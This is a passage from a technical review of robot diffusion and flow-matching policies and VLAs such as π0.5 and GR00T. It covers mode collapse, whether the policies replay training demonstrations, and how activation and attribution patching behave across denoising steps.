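Matching raised the response from 0.24 to 1.93, and the share of Push-T rollouts that took the less common direction rose from 2.4% to 35%. The table gives the percentage of rollouts in the rarest mode and the task performance, also as a percentage. Performance is target coverage for Push-T and success rate for the other tasks.

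| Task | Rarest mode, ordinary | Rarest mode, matched | Performance, ordinary | Performance, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2.4 | 35.0 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| Stack Blocks | 3.3 | 20.0 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Place Bread | 4.4 | 33.3 | 100 | 97.8 |
| Place Shoe (four modes) | 0 | 16.0 | 100 | 93.3 |
| Rotate QR Code (four modes) | 0 | 11.1 | 86.7 | 73.3 |

On two tasks with a real humanoid robot, ordinary policies always used the same hand and matched policies used each hand half the time. That result comes from one training run per condition and at most 20 rollouts each.

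Recovered modes sometimes performed poorly. In Rotate QR Code, the mode that ordinary training had lost succeeded in only 40% of the rollouts that attempted it. Zhang and colleagues think the policy was still learning it. Matching might also do some harm. It leaves the noise in the batch as a whole unchanged, but for an observation with only one demonstrated action, the network trains mostly on noise that resembles that action, even though it has to handle any noise when the policy runs. Starting the matching at the beginning of training lowered Push-T coverage to 90.3%, compared with 95.4% when it started at epoch 50. Starting at epoch 100 kept coverage high but left 77% of rollouts going in one direction, since the policy had already lost some of its variety.

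Because of these results, commitment should be measured only after testing whether the policy still has several modes. If only one mode remains, every noise sample leads to it, the predicted clean action never changes mode, and re-noising an action and denoising it again gives the same mode, even from pure noise. All three measurements would then show very early commitment, even though the policy had only one mode to choose.

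The basic test is to draw many noise samples for one observation and count the modes of the finished chunks, using the same sampler and number of steps as in the later experiment. Finding a rare mode can take many samples. If a policy takes a route 2.4% of the time, a test with 50 samples has about a 30% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 124 samples.

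### Where in a task the choice arises

A policy with several modes has to choose between them only at some observations. *NoMaD* (Sridhar, Shah and colleagues, 2023), a diffusion policy for mobile robots trained on more than 100 hours of driving, is an early example. Without a goal, its sampled paths followed the corridor and then split at junctions, but a goal image narrowed them to one direction. So not every diffusion policy collapses to a single mode, and the conditioning can determine the choice before the noise affects it.

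Jia, An and colleagues (2026) build on this unevenness in *MARS Policy*. Their flow-matching policy starts each call from a blend of Gaussian noise and the robot's recent actions:

start = (1 - w) · recent actions + w · noise

A small network uses the observation to predict a separate weight w for each action coordinate. An extra training loss raises w when the starting points vary less than the actions that followed similar recent motion in the demonstrations. In a navigation task with four openings, w was high at the junction and low elsewhere. The policy takes fewer denoising steps when w is low, which cut the time per policy call on real robots from about 28 to 5 milliseconds.

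One could use w to decide where to look for commitment, with some caution. The loss matches situations by recent motion alone, so w may rise when two scenes with similar recent motion look different and call for different actions, even though each scene allows only one. Any spread of actions, including small variations within a single mode, also affects w.

Jia and colleagues' comparisons show how easily the number of modes changes. Ordinary flow matching kept all four openings in use, with 20, 24, 29 and 24 of 100 rollouts. When they added a loss on the finished action, which speeds up learning, the counts became 10, 36, 40 and 4. For tasks with two modes they report a balance score,

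balance = 2 · (successes in the rarer mode) / (all successes)

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when one mode has disappeared. On a real robot that could grasp a cup by its rim or handle, their policy scored 0.8 with a quarter of the demonstrations, and again with twice the training. Ordinary flow matching lost most of its balance in both cases. With ten rollouts per policy, a score of 0.8 could mean four successes against six, so only large differences are informative. Jia and colleagues suspect overfitting to details such as the robot's exact starting pose. A mode can therefore disappear late in training, and a test on one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

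### Modes that last a whole rollout

Counting finished chunks describes only one policy call, but a robot makes many calls, each with new noise, so it could start left on one call and turn right on the next. Different chunks can also lead to the same motion, for instance when an arm with spare joints reaches one point in several postures.

Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, test for modes at the level of rollouts. They add a steering network that picks the noise at each call, much as DSRL does, but also receives a code z that stays fixed for the rollout. A second network tries to guess z from the states the robot visits. The two train together, and the steering network earns a reward when the guess is right. If different codes can produce recognisably different rollouts, the guesses become accurate. The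 score is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and states, which is how much the states reveal about the code:

score = average of [log q(z | state) - log p(z)]

Here p(z) is the probability of drawing the code, and q is the probability that the second network assigns to it. With four equally likely codes, the score can't exceed log 4, or 1.39. For policies trained on demonstrations with one, two and four goals, the score was 0.00, 0.58 and 1.06. The ideal values for fully distinct modes are 0, 0.69 and 1.39, so the test ranked the policies correctly but somewhat underestimated the number of modes.

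A low score may only mean that the steering network failed to find the modes. A high score shows that some choice of noise produces distinct behaviour, but random noise may not. Counting modes under ordinary sampling is still necessary.

The same study found that reinforcement learning often removes modes. In a lifting task with two solutions, the original policy used both about equally but succeeded only 14% of the time. After fine-tuning with DPPO, it succeeded 99% of the time, almost always with the same solution. In an obstacle task with 24 routes, the original policy reliably completed 20 of them, compared with about six after DPPO and two after DSRL. Adding the mutual-information score to the reward preserved about ten routes with either method. A VLA fine-tuned for success may therefore lack options that its imitation-trained version had.

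### No direct measurement in π0-class models

No one appears to have published a measurement of commitment, in any of the three senses, for π0, π0.5 or a similar VLA. The evidence on collapse also comes from smaller policies, most of them trained on a single task. Zhang and colleagues tested only Diffusion Policy and a version of it that takes 3D point clouds as input.

Standard LIBERO is probably a poor benchmark for studying how a sample settles on one of several actions. π0.5 succeeds there as often with one denoising step as with ten, although one step executes something close to the average action. If the observations often required a choice between very different actions, that average should fail. A better test would use a two-armed robot, an object that either arm can pick up, and an instruction that doesn't specify the arm. The first step would be to check whether π0.5 ever uses different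 arms when given the same observation but different noise samples.

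## Whether diffusion policies replay their training demonstrations

A policy that always gives the same action for an observation may have worked it out from the scene, or it may be copying a demonstration recorded in a similar scene. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that diffusion policies copy. They propose that such a policy works like a lookup table, which finds the training observation closest to the current one and returns the action chunk recorded there:

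chunk(o) = a_i, where i minimises the distance between e(o) and e(o_i)

Here o is the current observation, o_i is a training observation, a_i is the chunk that followed it, and e is an encoding learned by the network.

A policy that replays the wrong demonstration still fits the hypothesis, which is about where actions come from, not how good they are. He et al. also think a diffusion policy's randomness comes from slight variation in which demonstration it returns.

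### Three premises

The argument assumes that a perfectly trained denoiser reproduces its training data, that robot datasets are small, and that actions have few dimensions.

The first premise follows from the training loss. If the data hold k chunks for one observation, the ideal predicted clean action is a weighted average of them, where chunk a_j has a weight proportional to

exp(-‖x - tau · a_j‖² / (2 · (1 - tau)²))

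As tau approaches 1, nearly all the weight goes to one chunk, and the sample ends at that chunk. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Baptista and colleagues that ideal sampling at a training observation returns exactly the actions stored for that observation, each equally often. Episodes almost never repeat an observation exactly, so the policy usually has only one stored action to return.

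However, this theorem covers only training observations. For a new observation, the loss doesn't determine whether the network returns the nearest chunk, blends several or does something else. When each observation has only one recorded action, ideal regression also returns that action, so the theorem can't explain why a diffusion policy would replay demonstrations where a regression policy interpolates between them.

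The second premise is true of most diffusion policies, which typically have over 100 million parameters and train on 50 to 200 demonstrations. He et al. held out a third of the data to test whether such a policy has to overfit. The held-out loss was lowest around training step 650, when the policy could not yet accurately reproduce even its training motions.

That test measured errors in the actions, not task success. Chew Chia and colleagues compared two checkpoints of one policy on a simulated truck-unloading task. The checkpoint from step 20,000 succeeded about as often as the one from step 100,000, and its actions were more varied. A policy may therefore need to train well past the point of lowest validation loss, but not until it has completely memorised its data.

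Having few output dimensions does not by itself make a diffusion model memorise its training data. He and colleagues trained a diffusion network with 9.5 million parameters to generate points on the outline of a star, so each output was only two numbers. When trained on 20 points, the network generated samples that landed on those points, but a network of the same size trained on 100,000 points reproduced the whole outline. On an ellipse, a network trained on only a few points still filled in stretches of the outline where those points lay close together.

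The low dimension also makes copying harder to detect. Short, smooth arm movements resemble one another, so a newly computed chunk may lie close to a recorded one by chance.

### Grasping a cup

For their main experiment, He and colleagues recorded 30 demonstrations of a robot arm grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place. The positions were evenly spaced, except for an empty square in the middle of the workspace. A fixed camera and a wrist camera supplied the images. Each position had only one demonstration, so the policy was never trained on several ways of grasping a cup in the same place.

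They compared each motion the policy produced with the recorded ones, using a similarity score:

score = 1 - (distance to the nearest recorded path) / (distance between the two nearest recorded paths)

An exact replay of a recorded path scores 1. If the two nearest recorded paths are 4 cm apart and the policy's path runs midway between them, it is 2 cm from each and scores 0.5. If the cup is at the centre of a square formed by four training positions, the average of the four recorded paths would score about 0.29, assuming that the distances between paths are proportional to the distances between cup positions.

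At the training positions, the policy's paths nearly matched the recorded ones. When the cup was between training positions, the policy closely followed one of the neighbouring demonstrations. Its motions still resembled recorded ones when He and colleagues gradually moved the cup across the empty square or out of the fixed camera's view. This is good evidence against simple interpolation in this task, because an interpolating policy should have resembled individual demonstrations least between the training positions.

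He and colleagues also added unfamiliar objects, changed the lighting, and replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or dog. The score stayed near 1. In these tests, the cup remained at a training position and they replaced only the fixed camera's image, so the wrist camera could still provide useful information.

In two of seven such conditions, the policy followed a demonstration for the wrong cup position. He et al. observed that unfamiliar images tend to trigger one or two default motions. This is consistent with the lookup hypothesis, since the wrong demonstration could be the nearest one in the policy's encoding. But unless someone measures that encoding, any choice of demonstration is consistent with the hypothesis.

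In a workshop version of the paper, He, Liu and colleagues added two simulated tasks with 196 training demonstrations each. Moving a can had an average score of 0.88 and an average deviation of 2.0 millimetres from the nearest demonstration. Placing a square ring on a peg had an average score of 0.82 and an average deviation of 4.4 millimetres. Interpreting these figures would require knowing how a new human demonstration scores against the same 196.

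### Building the lookup table explicitly

If a diffusion policy is a lookup table, an actual lookup table should perform about as well. He et al. built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). Its encoder turns the two camera images and the hand's pose into one vector. They trained the encoder by contrastive learning, which moves the vectors of two altered copies of the same frame closer together and those of different frames further apart. When the robot runs, ALT finds the stored vector most similar to the current one and returns the actions recorded with it. If the best match falls below a similarity threshold, ALT flags the observation as unfamiliar.

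ALT and Diffusion Policy both succeeded every time when the cup was at the training positions. ALT took about 0.009 seconds per call and used 45.5 megabytes of memory, compared with 2.65 seconds and 5.3 gigabytes for the diffusion policy. The sampler may account for much of the speed difference, since Chi and colleagues' ten-step version was far faster.

The equal success rates are weak evidence that the diffusion policy and ALT work the same way, because a lookup table should do well when the cup is exactly where a demonstrator grasped it. In the two disturbed conditions where the diffusion policy chose the wrong demonstration, a version of ALT without the hand pose chose the right one. ALT therefore doesn't predict which demonstration the diffusion policy will follow.

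A simpler table that compared raw pixels also found the right demonstration every time at the training positions but completed only 63.3% of the grasps, so finding the right demonstration evidently does not guarantee a successful grasp.

### Other policies trained on the same data

The 2026 revision, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, also covers two other policies trained on the same demonstrations. Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), which predicts a whole chunk of actions in one pass, interpolated between demonstrations and performed poorly on unfamiliar images. A pretrained GR00T model also interpolated but remained robust. In their conference slides, He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) describe GR00T's behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a mix of interpolation and memorisation.

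Sparse data alone can't explain the replay, because ACT was trained on the same data and interpolated. Iterative denoising alone can't explain it either, because GR00T also denoises its actions but doesn't replay demonstrations. The revision attributes GR00T's behaviour to its extensive pretraining, but the models also differ in their image encoders and architecture. Training the GR00T architecture from scratch on the cup data would separate the effect of pretraining from these other differences.

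The word "robust" can mislead here as well, because a diffusion policy's motion can stay close to the demonstrations when the camera image shows a cat, yet still fail to reach the cup.

### More data makes the copying disappear

Chew Chia and colleagues designed an artificial task in which copying is easy to detect. Each observation consists of 16 numbers, only one of which matters. Each action also has 16 numbers. The first must fall in one of four narrow intervals (the task's four modes), whose positions depend on the observation. The other 15 are random and don't affect success, so they identify individual training actions. A new action is very unlikely to match a recorded one in all 16 numbers unless the policy has copied it.

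They first trained three policies on 1,000 actions each, with one, ten or a hundred actions per observation. All three often produced near-copies of recorded actions at the training observations, whereas new actions from the demonstrator were almost never that close to the recorded ones. The policy trained with one action per observation had memorised only one mode at each observation and stayed in it, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 barely helped it reach the others. The policy trained with a hundred had memorised actions from several modes, and it used all four evenly.

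When trained on 100,000 actions, one per observation, the policy produced almost no near-copies and covered the four modes as well as policies trained with several actions per observation. The first number of a recorded action differs by about 0.38, on average, from the first number of the demonstrator's other possible actions. A policy that only replayed recorded actions would have this average error however many observations it had trained on. Chew Chia and colleagues measured a far lower error, so the policy must have combined information from different observations rather than only replaying actions.

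They also tested the policies trained on 1,000 actions at new observations. Near-copies of recorded actions became rarer with distance from the training data, whereas a strict lookup table would return a recorded action at any distance. The decline was fastest for the policy with one action per observation. In 58% of the tests, fewer than 15 of this policy's 1,000 samples fell in any valid interval. A network can therefore memorise its training observations and still produce new actions elsewhere, although many of these may be wrong. The cup policy, however, kept to recorded motions between training positions, so the theorem alone isn't enough to predict what a policy does there.

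The number of training samples needed before copying stops depends on how well they cover the situations the robot meets, so 100,000 is not a general threshold. Images can vary in far more ways than the one number that mattered in the artificial task. In the truck-unloading task, Chew Chia and colleagues trained on 370,000 samples, and the policy with one action per observation still produced little variety. In one example, all ten of its samples approached the same grasp, while a policy trained with ten actions per observation reached three of the four possible grasps. Low variety does not prove copying, however, since the Push-T policies lost a mode even after training on both modes.

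### Large pretrained models

In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) tested how well a policy that relies only on retrieval performs on LIBERO. They stored every second frame of 1,693 demonstrations, about 137,000 entries. For each new observation, the policy finds the 13 closest entries, each from a different demonstration, and combines their action chunks, giving closer ones more weight. It compares observations using standard image and text encoders, with no policy training. The table gives success rates in percent, and the LIBERO-Plus rates cover 420 altered tasks.

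| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.7 | 85.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.9 | 80.2 |
| π0 | 71.9 | 42.9 |
| Retrieval, 13 neighbours | 91.7 | 82.4 |
| Retrieval, nearest neighbour only | 78.6 | |

Retrieval can evidently solve most of LIBERO, so high scores there are weak evidence that a VLA generalises. Combining neighbours worked much better than using only the nearest one, which suggests that blending demonstrations helps on this benchmark. The results do not show that VLAs themselves retrieve actions, and the π0 checkpoint performed below its published results.

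Grachev and colleagues compared the action chunks that eight VLAs produced on LIBERO with the training chunks for the same task. As a baseline, they did the same for human demonstrations left out of the comparison set. The VLAs' median squared distance to the nearest training chunk was 0.62 to 0.99 times the human baseline.

The VLAs therefore stay somewhat closer to the training data than new human demonstrations do, but exact replay would give a ratio near zero. A VLA could also end up closer by learning the average of the demonstrations, without copying any of them. If demonstrations scatter around a common motion with variance s², the expected squared distance between two independent demonstrations is 2s², but the distance from the average motion to each demonstration is only s².

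They also ran retrieval with features from each VLA's backbone. With π0's features, fine-tuning on LIBERO cut retrieval success from 86.9% to 17.9%, although the full fine-tuned policy scored 71.9%. A nearest-neighbour search over these features therefore can't easily explain π0's success. But they pooled image activations from only one layer, so other features could still support retrieval.

Grachev and colleagues caution that LIBERO's dense demonstrations may favour retrieval, and that LIBERO-Plus mostly changes how a scene looks without requiring new solutions. There is much better evidence that the VLAs they tested stay close to the demonstrations than that they replay them.

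### Replayed pieces can form new behaviour

Even a policy that replays every chunk exactly can produce a motion that no one demonstrated, because it may execute a chunk from one demonstration, take a new observation, and then execute a chunk from another. With 30 demonstrations and ten policy calls, there are 30¹⁰ possible sequences of source demonstrations, though most would not form a coherent motion.

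The effect of replaying an action chunk also depends on whether its commands are relative or absolute. A chunk that moves the hand 5 cm to the right of its current position will take the hand somewhere new when replayed from a new position. Replaying commands that specify absolute positions returns the hand to the recorded coordinates, as also happens in VLAs after experimenters inject activations from another run.

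A policy can copy the actions within each chunk from a demonstration and still generalise over a whole rollout by combining chunks in new ways. A test of replay should compare individual chunks with the demonstrations, because comparing only complete paths could miss the copying. It should also compare complete paths, to detect new combinations, and record which demonstration each chunk resembles most.

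### What an internal test would look like

You can't tell from a finished motion how the network produced it. Pan and colleagues compare a policy's actions with neighbouring expert actions, but this can't distinguish replay from interpolation because it ignores where the policy's action lies among the combinations of those expert actions.

They also measured how much an action changes after a small disturbance to the robot. On Push-T with position readings as input, this sensitivity was 0.45 for the flow policy and 0.90 for the regression policy. A lookup table's action should stay the same until another stored observation becomes the nearest, and then jump. These sensitivities are averages over disturbances, so they can't show whether such jumps occur.

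A more direct test would blend the conditioning c_A and c_B from two training observations while keeping the initial noise fixed:

c = (1 - λ) · c_A + λ · c_B

As λ rises from 0 to 1, a lookup policy should produce chunk A up to some point and then switch abruptly to chunk B, while an interpolating policy's output should change gradually. A blend of encodings may not correspond to any real scene, so the experimenter should repeat the test with photographs of a cup moved in small steps.

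The predicted clean action would help show where the switch happens. If it already matches one demonstration at tau = 0, the switch comes from how the first pass processes the conditioning. If it starts as a mixture of A and B and later moves to one of them, the switch happens during the later denoising steps. The second result could explain why Diffusion Policy replays demonstrations while ACT interpolates between them, since ACT has no later passes that could turn an average into one of the recorded chunks.

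To test the retrieval mechanism itself, an experimenter would need to find the encoding in which closeness to a training demonstration determines the action. A candidate encoding should predict which demonstration the policy follows for new images, including those where it follows the wrong one. Editing an image's encoding so that a different demonstration is nearest should then make the policy produce that demonstration's entire action chunk.

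The result would be easier to interpret if each training demonstration included its own distinctive motion that doesn't affect the task, such as a small wrist movement. A replayed chunk would contain one demonstration's movement at full size, while an equal average of four demonstrations with independent movements would typically contain a combined movement half as large.

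## Attribution and activation patching across many passes

To study instructions by activation patching, an experimenter copies an activation from a run with the correct instruction (the clean run) into a run with an altered instruction, and checks whether the output moves toward that of the clean run. In a language model, the main choices are the layer and the token. A policy that denoises its action chunk over several steps requires four more choices, and each can change the result.

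### Four choices to report

A patch in the action expert can cover one denoising step, several or all of them, whereas a patch in the backbone always covers them all.

The experimenter also has to decide whether the two runs share their noise. If they start from different initial noise, their activations reflect differences in both the noise and the instruction, and the patch transfers both. Under DDPM sampling, the runs should share the later noise draws too.

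Even when both runs start from the same noise, their noisy chunks differ after the first step because the two instructions lead to different actions. The clean activation can therefore come from the clean run itself, or from an extra pass that combines the clean instruction with the altered run's noisy chunk. Suppose the clean instruction leads to an action of 0.6 and the altered one to 0.4, and both runs start from noise of -0.8. Before the last of ten steps, the clean run is at 0.46 and the altered run is at 0.28. If the experimenter replaces the altered run's last velocity with the clean run's, 1.4, the altered run ends at 0.42, which restores a tenth of the difference between the two actions. An extra pass at 0.28 with the clean instruction gives a velocity of 3.2, and the run ends at 0.6, which restores all of the difference. The extra pass isolates the effect of the instruction better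 because it keeps the noisy chunk constant.

The experimenter can measure a patch's effect on one velocity, on the finished chunk or on a whole rollout. Later denoising steps may remove a change in one velocity. A change that reaches the finished chunk may still disappear during the rollout, because the next policy call starts from a new camera image and can correct the motion.

### How an edit reaches the finished chunk

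Suppose an edit at denoising step k changes the velocity by δ. With Euler steps of size h, the noisy chunk moves by h · δ. Each later step j multiplies a small displacement by the matrix

J_j = I + h · ∂v/∂x

Here I is the identity matrix, and ∂v/∂x describes how the velocity responds to each number in the noisy chunk. J_j is the Jacobian of the step. If the policy call has K steps, the edit changes the finished chunk by approximately

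J_K · J_(K-1) · … · J_(k+1) · h · δ

No later Jacobians act on an edit at the last step, so its effect is exactly h · δ. When small edits are made at several steps, their combined effect is approximately the sum of their individual effects.

With only one demonstrated action, 0.6, the velocity is (0.6 - x) / (1 - tau), and each of ten Euler steps has the Jacobian

J = 1 - 0.1 / (1 - tau)

The fraction of an existing displacement that survives each step falls from 0.9 at the first step to 0.5 at the ninth and 0 at the tenth, so the last step erases every earlier displacement. A component could therefore supply all the expert's information about the instruction and still show no effect when patched at any one of the first nine steps. Patching it at all ten steps would reveal the effect, and so would patching it only at the last step, provided the clean activation is computed for the current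 noisy chunk.

The same edit has different effects under other velocity fields. The table shows how much the final action changes when an experimenter adds 0.5 to the velocity at one step, which moves x by 0.05. In the "varied" column, the demonstrations follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. In the last column, half the demonstrations are -1 and half are +1, and the sample starts at a noise value of -0.03, so without an edit it ends at -1.

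| Edited step | Flow time tau | One demonstrated action | Varied demonstrations | Two actions, near the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.003 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.006 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.010 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.05 |

Near the split, a displacement of 0.05 at any of the first seven steps moves the sample across zero and changes the action from -1 to +1, a change 40 times as large as the displacement. A large patching effect may therefore mean only that the noise sample was close to the split between two modes. Repeating the patch with many noise samples would show whether the effect is typical.

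Attribution patching is a cheaper method that estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient:

estimated effect = (clean activation - altered activation) · gradient of the outcome

One backward pass gives this estimate for every layer, whereas activation patching needs a new run for each patch. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. In the last column of the table, the estimated effect is almost zero at the first nine steps, because by the tenth step the unedited sample is far from the split and the final Jacobian is nearly zero. The actual edit reverses the action at seven of those steps. If the outcome is the finished chunk, the experimenter needs to check some of the gradient estimates with real patches, including a few where the estimate is near zero.

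### Patching instructions in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7

The most detailed patching study of instructions avoids this problem by running the expert only once per measurement. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026), Wulff and Cangelosi drew 10,000 time steps from 378 recorded LIBERO-10 demonstrations. They altered the instructions in five ways:

- replacing a word with a synonym
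- replacing a word with a more general one, such as "kitchen appliance" for "stove"
- reversing a direction, such as left and right
- naming an object absent from the scene
- deleting the whole instruction

Wulff and Cangelosi patched the output of the attention block in each layer of the action expert. They measured the effect with the training loss, which compares one predicted velocity with the demonstration. They don't state whether the clean and altered runs used the same noise. In π0.5, most alterations left the activations nearly unchanged, which suggests that the runs did use the same noise.

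According to attribution patching, reversed directions had the largest effects in the early layers of both models, especially at layer 1 of π0.5 and layers 3, 5 and 7 of GR00T N1.7. In π0.5, the effects of all the alterations were concentrated in the earliest layers, around layer 6 and after layer 12. In GR00T N1.7, they were mostly in layers 0 to 10, although deleting the instruction had the strongest effect in the late layers. π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to changed verbs, and GR00T N1.7 to changed nouns. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect in either model, and in GR00T N1.7 it had about as much effect as substituting a synonym.

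The size of a change in activations did not always match the size of its effect on the loss. Wulff and Cangelosi also measured centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of activations arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Reversed directions barely changed this arrangement in GR00T N1.7, despite their large estimated effects on the loss. They suggest that "left" and "right" have very similar encodings, so a small change in activations can have a large effect.

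They then tested some layers with activation patching. For GR00T N1.7, the gradient estimates and the real effects had a correlation of 0.946, so attribution patching was a good substitute. For π0.5, the correlation was only 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimates were worst for reversed directions. At layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the gradient predicted a change in loss of about 0.001 or less, while real patches lowered the loss by roughly 0.05 to 0.35. Excluding reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097. The layer pattern for π0.5 therefore needs confirmation from activation patching, especially for directions.

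Each measurement used only one pass, so the disagreement can't come from running many denoising steps. For the same reason, the good agreement in GR00T N1.7 doesn't show that gradients would work across a whole policy call.

The signs of the effects are also hard to interpret, so their sizes are safer to use. By the study's formula, a negative effect means that restoring the clean activation lowered the loss, as expected if the altered instruction did harm. But Wulff and Cangelosi interpret negative values in the late layers as possible cases where the altered instruction helped.

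Measuring loss against the original demonstration further limits the conclusions. If "left" is changed to "right" in the instruction and the policy correctly goes right, this loss rises, but it can rise just as much if the policy misunderstands the new instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore claim only that language influences the predicted action, and they suggest rollouts as the next test.

Under the training loss, the expert also receives information that it wouldn't have on a robot. At flow times near 1, the noisy chunk already shows most of the demonstrated action. If the instruction mainly determines which of several actions to take, it may seem unimportant at these flow times, because the noisy chunk already shows which one was taken. Reporting the effects separately for each flow time would show whether the average hides this.

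### Inserting one task's activations into another

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang used much larger patches and tested them in rollouts. They recorded a policy's activations during one task (the source) and inserted them into a rollout of another (the destination), which had a different instruction and scene. For π0.5, they replaced the complete outputs of the last two expert layers.

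A rollout counted as overridden if its commands were closer in direction to those of the source rollout than to those of a normal destination rollout. This happened in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes with π0.5. The main measure excludes ties, where the two similarities differ by less than 0.05. A supplementary table that includes ties shows much weaker results for the other models. Of the models in that table, only OpenVLA-OFT predicts its actions by regression.

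| Model | Episodes | Overridden, ties counted | Ties | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 0.3% | Commands |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 77.9% | 20.9% | Commands |
| X-VLA | 2,907 | 52.8% | 32.7% | Hand velocity |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0% | Classification per episode |
| GR00T N1.5 | 180 | 6.7% | 5.6% | Hand velocity |

SmolVLA's override rate of 52.1% is little evidence of an override, because we would expect a rate near 50% if the insertion only disturbed the motion. When Grant and colleagues inserted random vectors of the same length into π0.5, 45.5% of 200 episodes counted as overridden. The patch was also weaker in SmolVLA, because it replaced only the output of each layer's feed-forward block and left the rest of the residual stream intact.

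The first version of the study reported an override rate of 57.0% over 270 episodes for GR00T N1.5, but the later table reports 6.7% over 180 episodes. There were too few ties to explain the gap. The 90 missing episodes can't explain it either, because even if all of them had followed the source, the rate would be 38%. The later figure compares hand velocities, so the conclusion for this model seems to depend on the measure. X-VLA's rate also fell, from 99.8% in the first version to 39.5% when based on commands with ties counted.

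The 99.6% result for π0.5 is robust, but it doesn't show that the expert's last layers store a plan for the motion. The patch replaced the output of the last of the expert's 18 layers, and only a final normalisation and projection turn that output into the velocity. Replacing it at every denoising step therefore fixes all the velocities, whatever the camera shows. The robot receives the source run's commands again, apart from an error caused by the noise. Replaying the recorded commands without any network would override the task just as well.

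Grant and colleagues also found that the measure stays high when the source activations are inserted in the wrong order. In one comparison of 54 episodes per condition, every episode counted as overridden when the activations were in their original order, and 87.0% still did when they were shuffled. Shuffled activations are unlikely to make the robot carry out the source task, so the measure evidently reflects the general direction of motion more than whether the robot performs the task.

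A partial patch is more informative because the expert can still respond to its inputs. Grant and colleagues blended source activations with the live ones in seven pairs of tasks, running five episodes per pair. None of the 35 episodes followed the source when the blend contained no source activations, 4 did when it contained a quarter, and 34 did when it contained half. Evidently, the activations don't need to be replaced completely for the policy to follow the source.

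Inserting activations into the backbone of π0.5 mostly made the robot stall, whereas inserting them into the expert sent it to the wrong place. Grant and colleagues conclude that the backbone encodes the goal and the expert encodes the movement. The contrast may also come from where they patched. Replacing the activations of the last expert layer determines the commands, but after a backbone patch the expert still has to compute an action from conditioning that doesn't match its other inputs.

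They also gave π0.5 an empty instruction and inserted backbone activations from a run with the correct instruction. This restored 88% of the lost success on LIBERO's Goal suite and 69% on Object. The gain on Spatial could be due to chance. They read this as evidence that vision dominates, but the inserted activations could also have carried information from the instruction.

### Ten denoising steps and fifty commands

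Sources differ on how many denoising steps this experiment used. The project page and the first version of the paper both list 50 for π0.5, with action chunks of 50 steps. The revised paper corrects the number of denoising steps to 10 and keeps the chunk length at 50, so 50 is the number of commands per chunk.

Grant and colleagues probably inserted the activations from each of the ten denoising steps at the same step of the destination run. They don't say so outright, and the commands shown in Action Atlas' *Setup & Tutorial*, the guide to their code, have no setting for it. But in one of their checks, the destination run started from the source run's initial noise, and inserting the activations reproduced the source action exactly. This should happen if the steps are matched, whereas reusing one step's activations throughout would generally give a different action.

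The same check revealed a problem with the simulated experiments. Once the patch fixes all ten velocities, they add up to the source action minus the source noise, regardless of where the destination run starts. The result is

final chunk = source chunk + (destination noise - source noise)

In the single-number example, a source run that goes from -0.8 to 0.6 moves by 1.4. If the destination run starts from 1.1 and moves by the same amount, it ends at 2.5. Normally the later velocities would change with the starting point, but the patch prevents this.

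Grant and colleagues measured errors of 2.18 and 3.73 with fresh noise, for an action of length 1.03. On a real robot, this mismatch weakened the override and made the gripper commands too large, so they reused the source noise there, which they had not done in simulation.

The high override rate for π0.5 holds despite this error because the measure compares directions over a whole episode, and the independent errors of many policy calls partly cancel. Task success is less reliable. A simulated robot may have failed after the insertion because its commands were full of leftover noise, in which case the failure is weak evidence about the activations. The error also makes the models harder to compare, because OpenVLA-OFT has no sampling noise.

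The mismatched noise may also explain why, in the blending test, similarity to the source rollout was highest (0.71) when the source activations were blended in at half strength and fell to 0.55 with full replacement. At half strength, the expert can still remove some of that noise.

### The tests on a real robot

For the real-robot tests, Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a UR10e arm using 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. Without patching, the model succeeded in 160 of 210 trials. They then patched activations from each of two tasks into runs of the other, and compared the results with unpatched runs and with runs patched with random vectors of the same length.

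Inserting the real activations redirected the robot far more often than either control, in both directions. In one direction, the robot performed the source task in 18 of 26 trials. It first reached for the source object in all 26, and the other eight went wrong only after it failed to grasp a soft toy. With random vectors, the arm moved incoherently. The controls show that the content of the activations matters, as expected if that content determines the commands.

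In 50 further trials, they moved the source object 10 to 15 centimetres before inserting the activations. The arm always went to the old position and closed its gripper on nothing. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

They conclude that the inserted activations contain a motor program tied to particular coordinates. But replaying recorded commands would produce the same behaviour even in a policy that tracks objects perfectly. Without the insertion, the policy reached the displaced object when given the source instruction, so it normally uses the camera to find its target. Its behaviour after the inserted sequence ended is better evidence for fixed coordinates, because the network was again running without inserted activations and it repeated fragments of its trained tasks at their training positions. It would help to know how often this happened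 and whether objects were still at those positions.

Patching an earlier expert layer at every denoising step would be a better test of what the expert represents. The later layers could still respond to the noisy chunk and the images, so an override would not succeed merely because the patch had replaced the output.

### Hiding parts of the image

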